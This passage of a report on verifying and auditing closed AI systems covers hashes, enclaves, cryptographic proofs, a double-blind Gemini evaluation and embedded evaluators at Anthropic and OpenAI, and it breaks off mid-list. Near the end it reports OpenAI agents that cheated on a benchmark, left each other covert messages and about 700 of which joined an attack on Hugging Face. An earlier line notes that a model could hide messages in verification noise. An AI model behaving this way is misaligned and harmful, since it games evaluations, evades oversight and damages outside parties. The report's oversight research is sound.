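### Systems that keep changing

A company can change a chatbot's system prompt in minutes and its filters the same day. It may also run several versions at once to compare how users respond. Outsiders who spend a month studying published code may end up with a good understanding of a version the company has already replaced. An auditor inside the company has the same problem, because engineers can change the system just as quickly when its code is confidential.

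Auditors can often rerun the same questions after every change to a system, because black-box tests work the same way on any model. A company could also publish a dated log of changes, with a hash of each version, so that auditors would at least know when to test again.

Open weights solve part of the problem for people who run the model themselves. AISI counts it as a benefit that the supplier can't alter or retire their copy, but the supplier can't repair that copy either.

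### A hospital assistant, built twice

Suppose a hospital in the European Union builds an assistant for its emergency department. A nurse types a short note about a new patient, and the assistant suggests how urgently a doctor should see them. The engineers build one version on a closed model, which they access through the vendor's interface, and another on an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. They fine-tune both on 20,000 past notes, each labeled with the urgency that doctors later agreed on.

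| Layer | Closed-model version: who owns it, and who could publish it | Open-weight version: who owns it, and who could publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and firmware | The chip maker, and only the chip maker | The same |
| Drivers and compilers | The chip maker. If it is Nvidia, the kernel modules are already public | The same |
| Frameworks | Many contributors, already public. Only the vendor could publish its private changes | Many contributors, already public |
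| Original training code | The vendor, and only the vendor | The model's developer, and only the developer |
| Original training data | Many rights holders. The vendor could publish its list of sources and whatever the law lets it share | The same, with the developer in place of the vendor |
| Original weights | The vendor, and only the vendor | The developer, which has already published them |
| Fine-tuning notes | The hospital controls them and patients have rights over them. The hospital could publish properly anonymised or invented examples | The same, but no copy leaves the hospital |
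| Fine-tuned weights | The vendor holds them, and the hospital cannot download them. The vendor would need the hospital's agreement to publish | The hospital, if the model's licence allows it and the weights do not reveal patients' details |
| Serving code | The vendor, and only the vendor | Mostly public already. The hospital could publish its own additions |
| System prompt and filters | The hospital could publish its prompt, and the vendor its filters | The hospital |
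| Logs | The hospital and the vendor each hold some. Either could publish only anonymous totals | The hospital, again only as anonymous totals |

Even with open weights, the hospital could not open the whole stack unless the chip maker, the model's developer, the owners of a vast number of web pages and thousands of patients agreed. Open weights also do not always come with an open licence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the company's own licence, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls Kimi K3's licence restrictive. The hospital would have to read such a licence before sharing its tuned version.

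Now suppose nurses notice that the assistant takes chest pain less seriously in women. An auditor collects 600 notes about chest pain, copies each one with only the patient's sex changed, and runs every pair. The fine-tuned model rates the woman as less urgent in 66 pairs (11%), and the original model does so in 12 (2%), so most of the bias came from fine-tuning on the hospital's own notes. The auditor can find this with either version, as long as the closed vendor still offers the original model.

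With the open weights, the hospital can fine-tune the same starting model again without the suspect notes, and another auditor can repeat the test on identical files a year later. If the model is closed, both depend on the vendor keeping the old version available. The remaining 2% came from somewhere in the original model's training, and the auditor can trace it only if the hospital chose a fully open model such as Apertus.

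### Which obstacles also stop a confidential audit

| Obstacle | What it blocks | What an auditor could still see in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets and copying | Publication only | Code, weights and hidden reasoning, with some risk of a leak |
| Misuse of weights | Publication only | The weights, on the developer's machines |
| Personal data | Publication, and some confidential disclosure | What is necessary and proportionate, but not material that is illegal to hold |
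| Copyrighted data | Mostly publication | The data itself, unless a licence contract forbids showing it |
| Components owned by others | Both, unless the owner agrees | Only what the owner has published or is willing to show |
| Cost of a release | Mostly publication | Untidy files, with engineers to explain them |
| Constant changes | Neither outright, but findings from both go out of date | The version in use that day, and later ones if access continues |

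## Can a closed system be checked without revealing its secrets?

Companies can share most of what they decline to publish with an auditor in confidence, but the auditor must then verify that customers get the same system. Access to the source code is not enough to verify this, as the cases of X's feed and Huawei's equipment showed. Engineers and cryptographers have developed several ways to do it, some of which keep the code and weights secret.

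### Swapped models

A customer who requests a hosted model by name gets back text that doesn't identify the model that wrote it. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), earlier researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers statistically incompatible with the weights Meta had published. This is not necessarily fraud, since storing the weights with fewer digits also changes some answers.

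*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. One service sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen scored 42.9% and the real GPT-4o-mini 44.6%, so a customer who compared only those scores would not have noticed the difference. The gap was larger on competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini 14.4%.

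Statistical tests catch many model swaps cheaply. The tester sends prompts to the suspect service and compares its answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) could detect a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, for a few cents. Their test also stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services they tried.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can compare a reseller's service with the company's own but have nothing to compare the company's service with. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that a company can change how it serves a model without replacing it. The serving configuration behind a single model name kept drifting and rotating through many states, which tests for telling models apart typically don't detect. The paper also cites earlier work that found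 software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitutions.

### Hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint has 64 characters whether the file contains one sentence or a terabyte of weights. Changing a single digit produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so if two people's hashes match, they have the same file. Computing the hash takes almost no computing power compared with running the model.

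A company can publish the hash of a secret model without revealing anything useful about the weights. This commits the company to one file. If an auditor tests that file in private and prints its hash in the report, the company cannot later pass off a different file as the audited one. But people outside the company can't compute the hash of a file they don't have, and the company could publish the hash of one model while its servers run another. Outsiders still have to trust the company, or somebody who watched the servers load the file.

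A hash also covers only the file it came from. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes software that hashes a model's weights and some of its numerical settings. The paper notes that a proper register would also need to record the version of the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the rules for choosing each token, and the version of the serving software. A hash of the weights would have stayed correct throughout the Claude faults of 2025.

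### Rebuilding programs from source

For ordinary programs, an auditor can read the source code, but the server runs a compiled file. A reproducible build, which Huawei lacked, lets the auditor check that the file came from that source, because anyone who compiles the same source gets a file with the same hash. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that users don't have to trust any particular rebuilder, since one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The main drawback is the engineering time needed to eliminate everything that varies between builds, such as the date and the exact version of each tool.

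In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack that defeats anyone who relies on reading source code. It works on the compiler:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would see this, so the attacker adds another rule. Whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both rules into the result.
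3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and puts the original source code back.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean. But people have to compile the next compiler with the one they have, which inserts the rules again. Reproducible builds do not help if everybody starts from the infected compiler, because they all get the same backdoor and the same hash.

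Wheeler developed a defence. The auditor compiles the compiler's source code with an unrelated second compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the original compiler has not been tampered with, the final file should be identical to the one the original produces from its own source code. An attacker could escape this test only by infecting both compilers in matching ways.

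The same problem recurs at the bottom of the stack. Trask and colleagues concede that the lowest-level code in a processor is closed and that nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild it, so users have to trust Intel or AMD. They find it somewhat reassuring that every customer gets the same code, which makes it hard to target one victim.

### Running the model again

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the weights can check individual answers. The company logs its prompts and answers, and the auditor reruns a random sample. Suppose the company secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests. A sample of 300 has a

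1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of including at least one of them. The auditor pays only for the computing power to answer 300 requests.

The rounding differences that stop a repeated training run from matching the first one also affect a model's answers. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same model, given the same input and random numbers, may produce different text on different processors. Once one word changes, everything after it may change.

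One solution is to allow for some noise. In *DiFR* (2025), the checker scores every token of the company's answer by how well it fits the recomputed predictions, then tests whether the discrepancies are too large for rounding to explain. This catches a wrong model or an undeclared reduction in precision, but a company that keeps its cheating within the allowance can attribute the discrepancies to the hardware. A model or an insider could also use the allowance to hide messages in ordinary-looking answers.

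*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes the allowance. The researchers found that outputs repeat exactly when the hardware, software versions, weights, division of work among processors and batch size (the number of requests processed together) are all fixed. Only the batch size normally changes from moment to moment, so the company would report it with each answer. The researchers could then predict the exact outputs of four types of Nvidia processor, so the check becomes pass or fail.

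Anybody can run this check on an open-weight model. For a closed model, the company has to give the weights to a checker it trusts. The checker has to trust that the log is complete, although customers who keep their own copies of the answers can compare them with the log.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is an isolated, encrypted part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot look into. Companies use enclaves mainly to process confidential data on rented computers. Trask and colleagues explain how a user can confirm what is running inside one:

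1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip uses it to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it.
3. The user sends a random number. The chip replies with a signed statement containing that number and the hashes. This is remote attestation, and the random number shows that the statement is new.
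4. The user compares the hashes with those of the software they expect. If they match, the user sends the secret data through an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read.

Everything the enclave keeps in memory is encrypted with a key that exists only while the enclave is running. The machine's owner can switch the enclave off but should not be able to read its contents or replace its software unnoticed.

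The attestation proves that particular software is running on a genuine chip. It does not show that the software is harmless, so somebody has to read the source code and match it to the hash in the attestation, preferably through a reproducible build. Users must also trust the chip manufacturer to guard its keys and not to collude with the cloud company.

Physical access to the machine is a further danger. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, warns that enclaves give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Participants discussed enclosures that detect tampering and, for rival countries that want to check each other's data centres, sensors that measure how much power the chips draw. These readings can indicate roughly what kind of work the chips are doing. They are too coarse to identify a model, but they also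 reveal few secrets.

### An audit inside an enclave

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit designed around enclaves. The auditor loads the test questions and the company loads the model, and neither can see what the other loaded. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave runs it only if its hash matches the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement showing that the audited model produced it.

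This deals with the identity problem directly, but the prototype was slow. It ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's enclaves, which could not use GPUs, and stored each weight in only four bits to save memory.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Four ordinary cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Eight ordinary cores, at the enclave's hourly price | $3.01 | 3.54 |
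| One L40S GPU, with 16-bit weights | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as four ordinary cores (5.80 ÷ 2.61), mainly because it needed a larger machine. The paper's other headline figure, 21.7, compares the cost of four ordinary cores with the GPU's (2.61 ÷ 0.12). Its introduction presents this as the cost of the enclave compared with the GPU, but that ratio is about 48 by the prices in the table. Nearly all of the gap comes from not using a GPU, and little from the encryption.

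The four-bit weights also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to about 51%. Schnabl and colleagues let the enclave certify that the small model came from the full one, so that a company can test the small model and sell the full one. This is a weak point, because the certificate doesn't prove that the two models behave alike.

Newer processors have removed much of this slowdown. Nvidia's H100 and its successors can take part in an enclave, and McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, put the extra time for ordinary use at about 5% to 7%. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave services, so it has an interest in low figures. They also report a test in which Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, recorded the activations of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, as it ran on eight GPUs. The enclave added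 33% to 38% to the running time in that test, because the recording tool makes the main processor send instructions to the GPUs one at a time, and each has to cross an encrypted link.

An auditor could therefore get some white-box access to a large closed model without holding its weights. However, the very largest models need several terabytes of memory, and the AViD summary described existing enclaves as generally unsuitable for them.

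### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A cryptographic proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip maker. The company commits to its weights, then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. A proof that also reveals nothing about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and a shortcut can check the result without redoing the multiplication. Suppose table A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and table B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The server returns (4, 10) and (10, 21) as the rows of A × B, but the last number should be 20.

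The checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and multiplies each table's columns by them. The claimed result gives

(3×4 + 2×10, 3×10 + 2×21) = (32, 72).

Doing the same to B gives (6, 13), and multiplying A by that gives

(1×6 + 2×13, 3×6 + 4×13) = (32, 70).

The two don't match, so the claim is false. For tables with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 125 billion steps, while this check takes about 75 million. A false claim passes only if the random numbers cancel the error, which is very unlikely when the checker draws them from a large range.

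In this example the checker sees both tables. Real systems use more elaborate methods based on the same idea, and put the weights in commitments, which work like the sealed envelopes in the Swiss voting system. They also have to cover the steps of a model that are not multiplications.

Until recently, the proofs took far too long to be practical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a system from 2024, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed another, DeepProve, on ordinary processors. In November, Solberg (2026) presented a much faster system in *Sable* and described FlashProve, which Anthropic developed at about the same time.

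| System | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds for 16 tokens, on 32 processor threads |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, on one GPU working on 24 requests at a time |

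The rows are not strictly comparable, because the systems prove different things. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choice of words and the decision to stop. Producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the reply, and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The proof is a 135-megabyte file that takes 19 seconds to check. It is also not zero-knowledge. Each proof leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, where a customer wants to know whether a host is running the advertised one.

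FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes. By default, a proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation of the text so far. Another option covers every token of a stored reply but checks them more loosely. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of words, and it wouldn't detect that the company had cut a reply short. Each commitment to the weights also allows at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that has no such limit but stores about 32 bytes per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

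These systems also require the company to run a slightly different model. Cryptographic proofs work on whole numbers, but language models normally use rounded decimals, so the company has to convert the model and serve that version. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests, the converted versions of two related models scored within two percentage points of the originals, so most of the changes were probably harmless. An auditor would still have to test the converted model rather than the original.

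*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a faster method. The server commits to every intermediate number in the computation, and the customer asks to see a small, randomly chosen part. Committing takes about six milliseconds and checking about twelve. But the customer sees the weights used in the part they check, and a random check can miss a small change elsewhere.

With a proof, the user no longer has to trust the chip maker. The user still needs to know that the commitment belongs to the model the auditor tested, and has to trust the program that checks the proofs. The proof doesn't cover a filter that the company adds in front of the model, and it doesn't show whether the model is any good.

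### The double-blind test of Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on August 27, 2026 that outsiders had tested a closed Google model with questions Google could not see. When evaluators send test questions through a company's normal service, the company can see them. Even if nobody at the company intends to cheat, the questions may end up in the training data for its next model. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but companies almost never allow that.

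The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was small, inexpensive and by then about a year old. AVERI, a research institute led by Miles Brundage of *Frontier AI Auditing*, ran one of the two tests. It used prompts that no model had ever processed, which the benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied from the reserve of its AILuminate safety test. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other test, using its own prompts to try to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides. Google supplied the model and the cloud service, on which an enclave combined an Intel processor with one Nvidia H100.

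The technical report by Trask and colleagues sets out the procedure:

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the test code.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. This gives that party no special power except to switch it off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
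5. Each uploads its secret material and its code, and may black out parts of the code.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should get them.

The blacked-out code is the hard part to check, because a hidden line could copy the prompts and send them to Google. But even secret code consists of elementary operations that aren't secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. The designers therefore have the software check that the hidden lines use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send anything out of the enclave. The evaluator doesn't learn what the hidden code calculates, but knows that it can't leak the prompts.

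In the Gemini test, this check was incomplete. The model relied on Google's own versions of some operations, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. Trask and colleagues write that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted", and that AVERI knew this and accepted it. They report two more gaps: outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build includes private signing keys, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

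OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. The technical report supports the claim about the weights better than the claim about the prompts. Enclaves are meant to protect users from the machine's owner, but here the owner was Google, from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions. AVERI had to trust Google's verification service and Google code that it had not read. This arrangement still protected the questions considerably better than typing them into Google's ordinary interface would have.

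AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses to the MLCommons prompts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), they then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, and nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that the method can work on a real product, but not how safe the product is. AVERI took no payment for the test.

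The technical report puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure from Nvidia that was not measured in the test. Legal agreements and code review took much more effort than the computing.

The test also did little to solve the identity problem. The attestation identified the software in the enclave, but the technical report describes no step linking the weights there to the ones behind Google's public service. Google could provide that link by serving customers from enclaves too, as in the last stage of *Attestable Audits*, or with less effort by publishing a hash of the weights and letting an inspector check the servers against it.

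Much of the progress since an earlier trial lay in getting companies to risk real secrets. In 2024, Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined went through a similar procedure using only public material, so nobody would have lost anything if the enclave had leaked. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The old open model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the results. The evaluators could see the model's whole design, which a company would not normally allow.

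### A valid attestation on a compromised system

Meta's use of enclaves in WhatsApp shows how they can fail. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta's servers cannot read them, but an AI model needs readable text to summarise a conversation. Meta therefore built a system that decrypts the messages only inside enclaves. The security company Trail of Bits examined the system before launch and published the results in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

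The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them serious. In several cases, a user's phone could have checked the attestation and found it valid while an attacker was reading the messages. The hash did not cover some of the information that the enclave loaded at startup, so a malicious insider could have changed the system's behaviour without changing the hash. The phone also accepted the enclave's own claim to have the latest security updates. The attestation did not contain a fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have reused it indefinitely.

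Meta fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly fixed four more. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits regards the problems as mistakes in building the system rather than flaws in the idea of an enclave, but expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

Users could not have found these faults by checking attestations, because the attestations were valid. The auditors found them by examining how the system worked. A company can keep its model secret inside an enclave, but somebody outside the company has to inspect the software around the model, and ideally anyone could. WhatsApp's system still fell short of that ideal, because outsiders could not fully reproduce the software images that run in its enclaves. The Gemini test did require a fresh random number, but outsiders could not fully reproduce its software either.

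### Publishing the hash now and the model later

Two weeks after X's August release, Tang proposed combining several of these methods. Companies often publish a system card, a document with safety test results, when they release a model. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company tested the model it sells, or whether it published all of the answers. A product called "Model 4.5" may be a different model tomorrow. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, which may be proprietary but whose components have hashes that anyone can compare. The proposal has three parts:

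- **A published identity.** The company includes a hash in the name of every version it deploys, and runs the model in a way that gives repeatable answers.
- **A recorded test.** The company runs the system card's tests in an enclave, which keeps a complete, unalterable transcript along with the attestation.
- **A later release.** The company deposits an identical copy of the model with a third party and commits in advance to the conditions for publishing it, for example once public models exceed it on every risk that people track.

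After the release, anyone could hash the file, compare it with the hash from years earlier, and rerun the transcript. Tang suggests that before the release, the company could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the model with that hash produced particular outputs.

The scheme would give a company a good reason not to deceive people today, because its model will later become public, but it wouldn't stop the company from doing so. It would also eventually give auditors full white-box access, when misuse of the model would matter less. If the gap between open and closed models stays at a few months, the wait might be fairly short.

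A recorded test proves only what happened in that test. The company could run it twenty times in private and record the best attempt, much as Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before its release. This would be harder if the company had to publish the model's hash before testing started and the test used questions the company had never seen. The hash would also have to cover the prompts, filters and serving software around the model.

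Companies would probably find the later release the hardest part to accept. It would show competitors how the model is built, and a company could argue each year that the model was still too dangerous or too valuable to publish. The third party would therefore need the legal right to publish without asking the company again. It would also have to guard a file that many people would want to steal.

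## What happens when evaluators are let into AI companies under confidentiality terms?

Hashes, enclaves and proofs can show which model produced an answer, but not why managers released the model, how the company uses it internally, or which safety tests it failed. To learn these things, an outsider has to read internal records and question staff. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

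### The proposal

Brundage and colleagues made a detailed case for such access in January 2026. They cite the need for secrecy and expert interpretation, and they also point out that readers learn little from a published test result. If a company announces that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests, readers usually can't tell exactly how the company ran the test, whether the result would hold for other requests, or whether the company left out another test that went badly. A longer publication could describe the test better, but it would still contain only what the company chose to include.

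Under the proposal, auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. The most sensitive material might be shown only to a few team members, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI model might summarise it for them. The public could get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full text.

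The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) express how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it requires | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about one system | Recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More secret information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
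| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, and an assessment of the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

For example, an auditor at AAL-1 who receives a folder of test logs mostly has to trust that the folder is complete. At AAL-4, the auditor would need a way to check whether it is. Enclaves like the one in the double-blind test of Gemini may eventually help, but they can't show what was left out of the folder.

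Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal. These organisations do this kind of work and would gain from more of it, which is a reason for some caution about the recommendations. However, people who have tried to audit AI companies also know best what gets in the way.

### From promise to contract

METR is a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give a team such as METR ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's finished models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not other companies did, and compared the team to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

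Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison between METR and bank supervisors within days, arguing that bank supervisors have a government behind them, whereas Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. That same month, Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that many questions remained open about the evaluators' science and independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), also from that month, raised the problem of how to make the results useful once evaluators have access.

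Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people told Reuters that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that the companies feared losing trade secrets, particularly through embedded staff taking them to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

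Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the talks involved editorial restrictions until October. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, since the same few organisations work with several competing companies. To protect confidential information, METR sorts what it knows into six levels of secrecy (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A ban on working at two companies at once would go further, but it would also shrink the small pool of qualified people. Having employees watch the evaluators seems worse, because staff might be less frank about their employer's safety problems with a colleague in the room.

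Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started. Its six members have company equipment and a place to work. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower publication rights.

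OpenAI announced its own terms in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Delays matter more in AI than in most industries, because a finding about a model is much less useful once the company has replaced that model.

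Some AI companies pay their evaluators and others don't. Neither company paid METR for the two investigations described below, though METR used their models for free. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays Accenture, and said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's October announcement says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, so the Accenture deal seems to fall short of Anthropic's own standard.

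### Two investigations

METR has published two investigations based on this kind of access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. One of the second report's three authors came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The table sets out the conditions of each investigation. Some details of the Anthropic work come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

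| | Anthropic's research | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Eleven weeks, August 12 to October 29 | Six days in three visits, July 29 to August 16 |
| People | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff | Three researchers |
| Material | About 15 interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
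| Out of reach | Unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models | The main model involved, and direct access to OpenAI's records |
| Company's right to redact | Any non-public information | Any non-public information, except the general scope and terms |
| Payment | None, but free tokens | None, but roughly $400,000 of free model use |

### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

If AI does a growing share of AI research, new models could arrive faster than anyone can test them. Outsiders can track when a company releases models, but they can't see its unreleased models or how its staff work.

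METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

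AP (2026) summed up METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it provides little information about messier work.

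Readers can't settle these doubts by checking the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say that there had been cuts and whether its findings depended on what was cut. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information. METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together. Other experts would most want to see evidence of that kind, since they might interpret it differently.

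METR's access produced a clearer result when it compared the public and private versions of a report Anthropic published in August on the risks of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, called that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

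METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, as Anthropic said, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones, so it is unclear whether METR's review influenced the decision.

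Even an expert outsider could not have made this comparison from public material. METR could report it without publishing anything a rival could use, because it only had to tell readers that Anthropic had been less sure in private than in public.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages by creating folders in a shared store of software packages.

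About 1,200 agents used this message board in five days, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they could generate the flag for any task. But their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated with the flags they already had.

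OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them in-house or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
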